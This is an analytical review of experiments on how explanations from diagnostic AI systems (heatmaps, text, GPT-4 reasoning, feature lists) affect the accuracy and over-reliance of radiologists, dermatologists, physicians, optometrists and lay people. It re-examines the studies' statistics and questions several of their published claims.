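The best results in the Kayser experiment came from text and a heatmap together, when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. That means right advice with a better explanation or wrong advice with a worse one. In those cases, participants with both were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone. (Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of 4.3 points for what seems to be the same comparison with no explanation.)

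Perhaps a wrong heatmap is easier to recognise than a wrong statement in fluent radiology prose. If the AI suggests a collapsed lower lung but the heatmap highlights the shoulder, a medical student can see the problem immediately. Participants' ratings fit this idea. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct the heatmaps were, but their ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern.

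The results for right advice with poor explanations support the same conclusion. Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. They probably went along with the text whether or not it was any good, which helped here because the diagnosis was right, so the higher accuracy is probably not a real advantage of text.

A hospital couldn't count on the 6.3-point gain, because it can't tell which cases match until an expert has checked both the diagnosis and the explanation. In the other cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heatmaps than with no explanation, and 3.9 points lower with text and heatmaps together (p = 0.06). Whether combining text and heatmaps helps overall depends on how closely the quality of a model's explanations follows the quality of its diagnoses. The researchers deliberately spread out the correctness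 scores, so their mix of cases may differ from what the model would produce in a clinic.

### Preferences and reading times

After the last condition, participants ranked the four supposed models.

| Display | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% | 36.0 |
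| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% | 39.6 |

Participants preferred text alone, by average rank, although it left them more susceptible to wrong advice than either display with a heatmap. They also judged the model 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, even though the network and its share of errors were the same in both cases. The text apparently made the model seem more accurate than it was.

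Reading the text took about seven seconds per X-ray, and adding a heatmap took almost no extra time. Participants didn't spend significantly longer on any of the four combinations of right or wrong advice with good or poor explanations. They therefore seem to have spent the extra seconds reading, with no sign that a poor explanation made anyone look harder. The physicians in the Prinster experiment also barely slowed down for wrong advice.

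### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

Written explanations might help more if they set out an argument in steps and their readers were specialists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

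The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which had received both the text and the images. In one case, a 59-year-old woman has pain in an eye that has been blind for years. Scans show a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. The diagnosis is uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

- The short output, which the paper calls standard, averaged 63 words and gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. For this patient, GPT-4 concluded that she had metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye.
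- The differential diagnosis averaged 209 words and listed five possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. Here GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first, and melanoma did not appear among the five.
- The chain-of-thought explanation averaged 189 words and went step by step to a single diagnosis. GPT-4 discussed the symptoms, the scans, the spread of the disease and the history of blindness, and arrived at metastatic melanoma of the eye.

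| Output | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | | |
| Short | 24 | 15 of 20 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 30 | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
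| Step by step | 23 | 16 of 20 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Each range in the last two columns has one end for advice with a correct explanation and the other for advice with an incorrect explanation. When the advice is a list of diagnoses, following it means giving the first diagnosis on the list.

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than radiologists without AI. It also beat the short-output group by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list group by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of them work, said in a news release that short answers and lists without explanation can create misplaced confidence.

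### Did the steps expose errors?

The hospital's warning is consistent with the results for the list but not with those for the short answers. The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists followed wrong advice in 34 of 120 readings (28%) with short answers and 28 of 92 (30%) with step-by-step reasoning. The added reasoning didn't make them more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis.

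The step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage in accuracy seems to come from readings where GPT-4 was right. By the same method, radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 in 340 of 460 readings (73.9%) in that group and 320 of 480 (66.7%) in the short-output group, a gap as large as the whole difference in accuracy. The gap arose because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned in steps and because radiologists were slightly more willing to accept its correct answers. Treated as acceptance rates, the figures give a *d′* of about 1.9 with steps and 1.8 with the short output, and much of that must come from the radiologists' own skill.

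The team tried to account for GPT-4's uneven performance. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-output group (p = 0.016). But among cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the steps made no significant difference. Accuracy was 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short output and 77.6% without AI. Scores that high suggest GPT-4 got nearly all of these cases right, so this check provides little evidence about catching errors.

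The experiment also had no condition that gave only a diagnosis. The short output for the woman with melanoma runs to three short paragraphs and mentions the eye, the liver and the bones, so the experiment compared a little reasoning with a lot. With only 23 to 30 people in each group, one group may have had better radiologists by chance, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% to 80% of readings. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop considering anything else. They cite research showing that people tend not to notice missing branches in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace possible causes of a failure. The list for the woman with melanoma did not include the correct diagnosis.

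But GPT-4 was wrong on more cases in this format, so these radiologists were not judging the same mistakes as the other groups. Radiologists may also have been more likely to make some of these errors on their own. For example, "metastatic carcinoma" is close to the truth for this patient, but the main analysis counted only fully correct answers. The radiologists also did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so giving the same wrong answer as GPT-4 was not necessarily over-reliance.

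The article dates the experiment to November and December 2025, but a preprint, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (2025), had reported identical results in March of that year, so the experiment may be older than the article says. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but on its own it was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so overall accuracy is again a poor measure of how well they supervised it.

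### Comparing the two experiments

| | Kayser and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Medical students and doctors, no specialist radiologists | Experienced radiologists |
| Task | Judge whether one suggested finding is present | Type in a diagnosis |
| AI | Network trained on chest X-rays, right in 70% of the chosen cases | GPT-4, right in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on the format |
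| Text | Evidence on the X-ray for one finding | Steps from the patient's history and scans to a diagnosis |
| Nearest thing to no explanation | The finding alone | A short output, often with some reasoning |

Neither paper found that readers rejected wrong advice more often with text explanations than with little or no explanation. The papers differ mostly in their conclusions, where one warns that text causes over-reliance and the other recommends step-by-step text as a way to catch errors.

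A difference in expertise is the most plausible reason text did more harm in the Kayser experiment. A radiologist who reads a good description of white patches can list other causes from memory, while a medical student may know only two or three. Family doctors and lay users, who often know less than the AI, have even less to check it against. The difference in tasks may also have mattered. Kayser's participants only had to accept or reject what the AI proposed, but the radiologists had to produce a diagnosis themselves, which may have encouraged them to think of alternatives.

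The AI's overall accuracy was similar in both experiments, so it explains little of the difference in their results. The information the AI based its text on may matter more. Kayser's network described features of the X-ray that a reader could look for. For the woman with melanoma, almost everything in GPT-4's explanation was already in the written case description, which included her scan results. GPT-4 could have written the explanation, and a radiologist could check its reasoning, without using the image. A careful reader might catch a flaw in the step headed "Pathological Confirmation". The case description says that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue, but not what the tissue showed.

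Other models also rely on text. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a medical model that received only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that also received the X-ray. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the vision-language models scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%. In the Song study, GPT-4o got 27% of cases right from the images, and GPT-5 got 76% right from radiologists' descriptions of them. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions for the improvement, although the change of model must have contributed. If a model's explanation draws mostly on a radiologist's description, a reader may find it convincing because it repeats that radiologist's observations.

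In the step-by-step format, none of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses came with a correct explanation, so the "misleading" combination from the Kayser experiment never arose. Spitzer and colleagues expected this because the steps are supposed to lead to the diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis should follow from at least one wrong step. (The steps may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.) This should have made errors easier to catch, but radiologists followed these wrong diagnoses about as often as wrong ones in the short output.

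The short output did produce some wrong diagnoses with correct explanations. Radiologists followed 25.0% of those, compared with 30.6% when the explanation was also incorrect. This is the opposite of what Kayser and colleagues found, but the percentages correspond to only two cases with correct explanations and three with incorrect ones, too few to be strong evidence.

Both experiments suggest that errors in the written reasoning don't deter readers from following the AI's advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it in 94.0% of readings where the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% where the reasoning was correct. In many of these cases, the radiologists probably already knew the answer and had no reason to study the reasoning. Kayser's participants were less skilled, but they too tended to accept correct advice when the explanation was poor. If readers mostly judge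 the diagnosis and skim the reasoning, they will rarely catch a wrong diagnosis by noticing an error in the reasoning.

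## Skin lesions: explanations in dermatologists' own terms

A short list of visible features might be easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning, and dermatologists already diagnose melanoma partly from such features. They examine a mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens, for signs such as black dots near the edge or several types of blood vessel. Only a minority of developers build explanations from these signs. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen explained the output with images, and eight used text based on concepts dermatologists know.

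### A diagnosis made from named features

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles). Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 dermatoscope images. They knew the biopsy result for each lesion and explained it by choosing features from a fixed list of ten for melanomas and eight for moles, then outlining where each chosen feature appeared.

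The team trained a network to predict these features instead of the diagnosis. If it detects at least two melanoma features, the system reports melanoma, and otherwise it reports a mole. Training minimised a combined penalty:

$$L = L_C + 10\,L_A$$

*L<sub>C</sub>* is large when the network predicts the wrong features. *L<sub>A</sub>* is large when the Grad-CAM map for a feature doesn't match the region the dermatologists outlined. The system was right on 81% of test lesions, about the same as an ordinary network trained without the annotations (80%).

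Clinicians see each feature in words, with a note on how strong the evidence is, and a white outline on the lesion. The outline comes from Grad-CAM. The team chose an outline because the dermatologists they consulted complained that a coloured heatmap hid the lesion.

With an ordinary heatmap, readers have to guess why a region mattered, which Chanda and colleagues say invites confirmation bias. Naming the feature removes some of the guesswork, and the two-feature rule ties the names to the diagnosis, since the system can't report melanoma without detecting melanoma features. But the rule covers only the step from features to diagnosis, and the network might detect "grey patterns" from something else that tends to accompany them.

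When the system diagnoses a mole, the benign features it shows play no part in the decision. Under the rule, it reports a mole because it found fewer than two melanoma features. The most common benign feature was "melanoma simulator", which the paper's supplement defines as a mole that has melanoma features but is benign. One annotator had chosen it for most of the moles. A dermatologist can't check this feature by looking, because it only restates the diagnosis. The mammogram readers in Nottingham got no explanation when the AI missed a cancer. If this system mistook a melanoma for a mole, dermatologists would get an explanation, but it might give them nothing to test.

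### More confidence and trust, little change in accuracy

The 116 clinicians in the first reader study were all dermatologists except one specialist nurse. Each diagnosed 15 lesions, about half of them melanomas. The three phases were at least two weeks apart. In the first phase, working alone, they also picked features from the list and outlined them. They could answer "melanoma", "mole, leave in" or "mole, excise". The table combines figures from the paper and its supplement. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rows directly below it.

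| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Moles diagnosed as moles | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the clinician would excise | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Moles the clinician would leave in | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
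| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1–10) | | 6.72 | 6.96 |

The AI's diagnosis significantly improved accuracy, but the explanation didn't improve it further (P = 0.34). In a post about the study, a member of the team wrote that this came as a surprise. The rows on excision are closer to what matters for the patient, and they look slightly worse. With explanations, clinicians would have removed almost exactly the same share of melanomas and a few more harmless moles. (Some of those removals would be reasonable, since German guidelines recommend excising certain types of mole.)

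Confidence and trust did rise significantly, but the reported increases of 12% and 17.5% make the effect sound bigger than it was. On the ten-point scales, the averages rose by about a quarter of a point, or less than 4%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one score goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the average percentage change is +25%, even though the average score stays the same.

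Clinicians also agreed with the AI more often with explanations (79.5% of cases) than without them (77.1%). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 1.2-point fall to a 10.9-point rise. Each clinician saw only about three lesions that the AI got wrong.

Since the AI was right on about 81% of the lesions, these figures imply that clinicians' agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from roughly 80% to 82%. *d′* is then about 0.5 in both phases. Explanations seem to have made clinicians slightly more willing to agree with the AI, without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

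### Watching where dermatologists look

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a revised system on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Most took part online with a webcam, and 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker on site. Each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, seeing only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with its explanations as well.

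This time accuracy improved, from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). On 16 lesions, that is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was significant in the webcam group but not in the smaller on-site group.

The revised system was more accurate in the team's own tests, but the team had dropped the two-feature rule to achieve this. The network now predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, so that it can also learn from unannotated images. In one example in the preprint, the explanation is that the AI predicted melanoma "because of" pseudopods, finger-like projections at the edge of the lesion. But the named features no longer determine the diagnosis, as they did in the first system. The network could report pseudopods and base its diagnosis on something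 else, so the explanation is closer to one added afterwards.

Dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the AI. Shown only the AI's diagnosis, they averaged 19.6 fixations per lesion when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 22.7 and 16.7, as one would expect with more on the screen. Difficult lesions could account for some of the gap between agreement and disagreement, because dermatologists tend to look at them longer and disagree with the AI about them more often. When the AI was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to gaze.

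Gesundheitsindustrie BW's press release *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists* claims that explanations reduced mental effort and fatigue in difficult cases. The study measured eye movements, not fatigue, and its evidence about effort is weak. Across all participants, people made slightly more fixations on harder lesions when they saw only the AI's diagnosis (a correlation of 0.14), but not when they also saw explanations (0.01). Yet within each group, the correlation with explanations was 0.13, which in the on-site group was slightly higher than without them. The combined figure mixes counts from two devices, one of which recorded about twice as many fixations as the other, and this can hide a relationship present in both groups. In the paper, Chanda and colleagues write that explanations did not reduce the mental load but perhaps redirected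 it.

The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the cases where the AI was wrong, but the on-site results can be used to calculate how often explanations changed the dermatologists' response to right and wrong advice, on net. The 25 dermatologists made 400 diagnoses in each phase. With explanations, correct diagnoses rose from 336 to 345, and diagnoses that matched the AI's rose from 342 to 355. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the dermatologists must have accepted right advice a net 11 more times and wrong advice a net two more times. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that explanations helped this group catch errors.

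### Did the two studies really disagree?

The gain in accuracy was significant in the second study but not in the first, yet the two gains may not differ. The P values imply rough 95% confidence intervals of −1 to 3 points for the first study and 0.6 to 5 points for the second. A true gain of one or two points would fit both.

Chanda and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference, if it is real. Participants in the second study only had to give a diagnosis, not rate their confidence and trust as well. The AI was also more accurate. Finally, the display showed only the explanation the system was most confident about, so participants had less to interpret and what they read was more likely to be correct. The last reason seems the most plausible. A more accurate AI should raise participants' accuracy with or without explanations, so it doesn't readily explain why explanations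 would add more.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. Both teams offered participants credit on the paper, and nearly 40 of the clinicians credited on the second paper also appear on the first, so many of the dermatologists in the eye-tracking study had probably already used the feature list and an earlier version of the system. In the first study, people more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2), while those who rarely practised it did worse with them, as family doctors and lay users may too. The second study found no such link (−0.08), but experience was measured in years in the profession, and a dermatologist can work for years without using a dermatoscope much.

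Explanations also came last in both studies, so practice could account for some or all of the 2.8-point gain. Chanda and colleagues point to research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering the images. A control group that saw the AI's diagnosis twice without explanations would show how much repetition alone improves accuracy.

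The second study also used only 48 lesions, compared with 196 in the first. If the AI made errors as often as in its own tests, it got six or seven of them wrong, or about two in each participant's set. The P value accounts for chance differences between dermatologists but not between lesions, so a different set of 48 lesions might have given a noticeably different result.

### Trusting an AI that gives your own reasons

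Because clinicians in the first study recorded their own reasons before seeing the AI's, the team could test whether people trust a system more when it reasons as they do. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{features both chose}}{\text{clinician's features} + \text{system's features}}$$

If a clinician picks three features, the AI picks two, and one appears on both lists, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap between clinician and AI was 0.27, almost the same as between two clinicians looking at the same lesion (0.28). This similarity mostly shows how rarely dermatologists choose the same features as each other, though Chanda and colleagues describe it as strong alignment. In about half of the comparisons, the two lists had nothing in common. Overlap was higher when the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than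 when both diagnosed a mole (0.23).

Among cases where they agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose only slightly with overlap (a correlation of 0.087). For melanomas the correlation was 0.23, which leaves about 95% of the variation in trust unexplained. For moles it was −0.1, so more overlap went with slightly less trust. The "melanoma simulator" explanation may be responsible, since many participants disagreed with it.

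Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more. On a ten-point scale, clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.80 when they didn't. Some drop is reasonable, because an AI is more likely to be wrong when a competent dermatologist disagrees with it. But a drop this large is harder to defend, because by the estimates above, the AI was right in about 84% of the cases where clinicians agreed with it and 70% of those where they overruled it. Clinicians seem to have marked the AI down heavily for disagreeing with them even though it was usually right, although trust ratings can't be compared directly with probabilities.

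To help dermatologists, the system also described its evidence as strong when it was certain and weak when it was not, but their average trust was almost the same in both cases (6.95 and 6.96). Calibrated trust would have been lower when the evidence was weak, provided that the AI really was less accurate in those cases.

Shared reasons could still be a useful cue, since two doctors who independently notice the same features each have some grounds for more confidence. But this system isn't independent of dermatologists, because the team trained it on their annotations. In the published *Peer Review File*, the team describes it as "by design tailored towards human preference". It may therefore miss the same melanomas dermatologists do, such as those without the classic signs.

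The effect on a clinician's confidence could be large. Suppose she diagnoses 66% of lesions correctly and the AI 81%, close to the figures in the first study. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are right in 89% of the cases where they agree. If she also misdiagnoses every lesion the AI misdiagnoses, the figure is 78%, lower than the AI's overall accuracy. Agreement would then be no reason to trust the AI more, and seeing her own reasons on the screen would only confirm what she already thought. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which people judged a machine to be more accurate when it made human-like errors, so people may be especially likely to trust a system that makes the same mistakes they do.

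To check whether this trust was justified, the team would have to compare how often the AI was right when its reasons overlapped with the clinician's and when they didn't. The paper reports only how overlap related to trust, but the reader data are public, so others could run the comparison.

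## Skin and eye images: users who know less than the AI

The dermatologists in Chanda's experiments could dispute a named feature because they already knew what it looked like and what it meant. Many people who use diagnostic AI don't know enough to do that. Family doctors see most skin diseases only occasionally, and anyone with a phone can photograph a mole and ask an AI about it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

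### Lay people judging moles

The lay participants first took a short tutorial on the ABCDE rule, which lists warning signs of melanoma such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. Each then classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The advice came from a real network, and the researchers chose the images so that the network was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant, close to its accuracy in tests.

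Everyone saw the network's prediction and its confidence. One randomly chosen group saw nothing else. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, or a written explanation. The table covers people who first judged an image without the AI, and shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they saw its output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
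|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Across all four displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and in every row the loss was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. An explanation that helped users spot the AI's errors would have broken this pattern. These explanations mostly seem to have increased the AI's influence, and the written one increased it most.

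The losses were larger than the gains partly because people had more chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. If they were about 70% accurate alone, both on images the AI got right and on images it got wrong, they would have disagreed with it on 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. With the prediction alone, they switched to the AI's answer in about 28% of disagreements when it was right and 21% when it was wrong. With the written explanation, the rates were 44% and 30%. By this rough calculation, *d′* rose from about 0.2 to 0.4, while the response bias *c* fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. The text may have made people slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but it mainly made them more willing to follow the AI.

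Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6) to the gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. But neither the extra gain when the AI was right nor the extra loss when it was wrong was statistically significant by itself. So there is reasonable evidence that the text made lay people follow the AI more closely, and weaker evidence that it did more harm than the other displays when the AI was wrong.

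By the break-even rule, the written explanation is better than the bare prediction if the AI errs on fewer than about 42% of cases. If a user's mistake does five times as much harm when the AI's advice is wrong as when it is right, the threshold falls to 13%, below the 17% error rate in the experiment.

Here too, the benefit depended on the type of mistake. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, which people mistook for cancer less often. Accuracy on these moles rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

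### Why the text was persuasive

Xu's team sent the diagnostic network's prediction to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. Whether the prediction was right or wrong, they told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else, which left it no opportunity to object. GPT-4V therefore justified the diagnosis but had no information about how the network reached it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

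In one case, the network mistook a dysplastic naevus, an odd-looking but benign mole, for melanoma. The explanation included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can see that the mole is lopsided, and the tutorial had taught participants to treat asymmetry as a warning sign. But judging this explanation also requires knowing how often harmless moles are asymmetrical. Kayser's misleading cases had the same problem, and the participants here had even less relevant knowledge.

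Xu and colleagues think text is persuasive because it is easy to absorb. Readers have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar images, but a written explanation connects the features to the diagnosis for them. Naming a feature may also change what people see. Someone unsure about a blurry edge may decide it is irregular after reading that it is.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and their ratings show that the quality of the text mattered little to lay people. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text improved accuracy by about 12 points more than heatmaps and 9 points more than similar images. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was good, accuracy fell 12 points more with text than with heatmaps (p = 0.033). These are a few results among many comparisons, and agreement among the dermatologists was only fair to moderate. Still, both results are consistent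 with lay people accepting written explanations they can't judge. Text also weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues' results give little support for their suggestion to show lay users displays, such as similar images, that encourage people to compare for themselves. Similar images caused the second-largest loss when the AI was wrong, perhaps because every image carried the AI's diagnosis and so could only be evidence for it.

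### Physicians with a much harder task

The physicians, who had six years' experience on average, looked at 12 photographs of skin disease and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. Most images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that appears in the skin. The rest showed one of 30 other diseases. The physicians had no patient histories and couldn't examine the patients.

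Without the AI, they put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | Correct diagnosis first, all cases | Correct diagnosis first, AI right (estimated) | Correct diagnosis among the three, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | +32 | +45.0 |
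| Heatmap | +21.6 | +27 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +26 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +22 | +36.9 |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any display. The estimates for right advice assume that it didn't change at all, and that the AI was right on 80% of images of the four main conditions, as the researchers had arranged. (In the team's own tests, the network averaged only 48% on those conditions, so the physicians saw a flattering sample.)

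Physicians gained less from the written explanation than from any other display, although it helped lay people the most. The differences between displays weren't significant for physicians, but they may have found more to disagree with in the text, including when the AI was right.

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice and call their expertise a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

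That is a sensible account of how expertise could help, but this experiment tests it only weakly. The physicians' first diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten, so wrong advice had very few correct answers to overturn. The published correlation between confidence and accuracy implies that about 26 physicians answered alone and then saw written explanations. Each received two or three wrong suggestions, so together they made roughly 60 readings with wrong advice. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have got about seven of those right alone, and probably fewer if the images the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

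Accuracy also misses much of the over-reliance that could happen in this task. If a physician first types "psoriasis", which is wrong, then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of Lyme disease, she has followed bad advice, but her score stays at zero. A lay person choosing between two answers always loses a point by following wrong advice. Xu and colleagues say the two groups' tasks differed too much for the studies to be directly comparable. A fairer measure would be how often physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis, which the researchers could count from the answers they collected.

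The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. With the AI, they put the correct diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, while copying the AI every time would have been right in about 80%. So when the AI was correct, they put its diagnosis first at most about four times in ten. They often listed it second or third, as a cautious doctor might do with a suggestion she can't confirm. But someone who is reluctant to follow any advice will reject some wrong advice without recognising the error.

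One result does favour written explanations for physicians. With them, more accurate physicians tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). Matching confidence to accuracy could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient. However, the result is based on only those 26 or so people.

### The comparison with medical students

The team also tested 320 medical students on the same task, and they relied more on the AI than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they got some cases right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After statistical adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

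This is better evidence than the comparison with lay people, but the definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and diagnosed 11.5% of images correctly would miss two wrong-advice cases in a row 78% of the time, so she would probably count as deferential. People who know more dermatology will look less deferential by this measure regardless of how they treat advice.

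The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, they scored 65.8% alone, and the others scored 72.5%. Xu told MIT News that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray by it. That may well be true, but the definition of deference would produce some of this gap by itself, because better diagnosticians are more likely to get a case right when the AI's advice is wrong.

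The team recruited physicians through clinical networks and online platforms. Its statistical tables include a coefficient for physicians aged under 18, so at least one participant presumably entered a false age or wasn't a physician.

### When the AI answers first

The study also varied when participants saw the AI's output. As described above, some judged each image alone, then saw the output and answered again. Others saw the output with the image from the start, answered, and then answered again with the output hidden.

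The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first, and physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate.

Reliance could still differ when overall scores are equal. If an AI is wrong on two images out of 12, seeing its advice first could lower accuracy by ten percentage points on those two and raise it by two points on the other ten, leaving the overall score unchanged. The share of lay participants who were deferential was about 8 points higher when the AI came first. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher, or 12 after adjustment. That adjusted increase was not significant (its confidence interval runs from a 4-point fall to a 29-point rise), and neither were any of the increases among lay people. Physicians who saw only a prediction were no more deferential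 when it came first.

Descriptions of this result vary in strength. In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues write that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when it was wrong. In the published abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they write only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, returns to the stronger version, describing clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when the AI came first.

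The cautious wording fits the data best. The 19-point rise is worth following up because it suggests that physicians who resist a written explanation after committing to a diagnosis may resist it less before they commit. But the measure of deference is poor, and Xu and colleagues overstate the result by calling it clear evidence for making people answer first. In Pesapane's mammogram study, answering first gave radiologists hardly any protection.

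### Optometrists and glaucoma referrals

The AI in Xu's study was trained on far more cases of skin disease than the people it advised had seen. In primary eye care, the AI and the optometrist may each have knowledge that the other lacks. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a study of optometrists deciding which patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, needed an urgent referral. The researchers trained models on routine eye care data to identify those patients. The models captured specialist knowledge that an optometrist might lack, but they relied on assumptions that might not hold in practice. An optometrist has clinical experience and knows the patient's circumstances.

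Gomez and colleagues call this a knowledge imbalance. They hoped explanations would correct it by letting optometrists compare the AI's reasons with their own experience, and they tried two kinds. Intrinsic explanations come from a model whose workings people can read, somewhat like the first melanoma system by Chanda's team. Developers add post-hoc explanations, such as heatmaps, to a model afterwards.

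The 87 optometrists were 51% accurate alone and 60% accurate with the AI, which was 80% accurate by itself. Explanations didn't improve their accuracy. Gomez and colleagues found that explanations made the optometrists less certain about when to trust the AI. Both kinds of explanation brought their referrals closer to the AI's than having no explanation did, and post-hoc explanations increased over-reliance on wrong recommendations.

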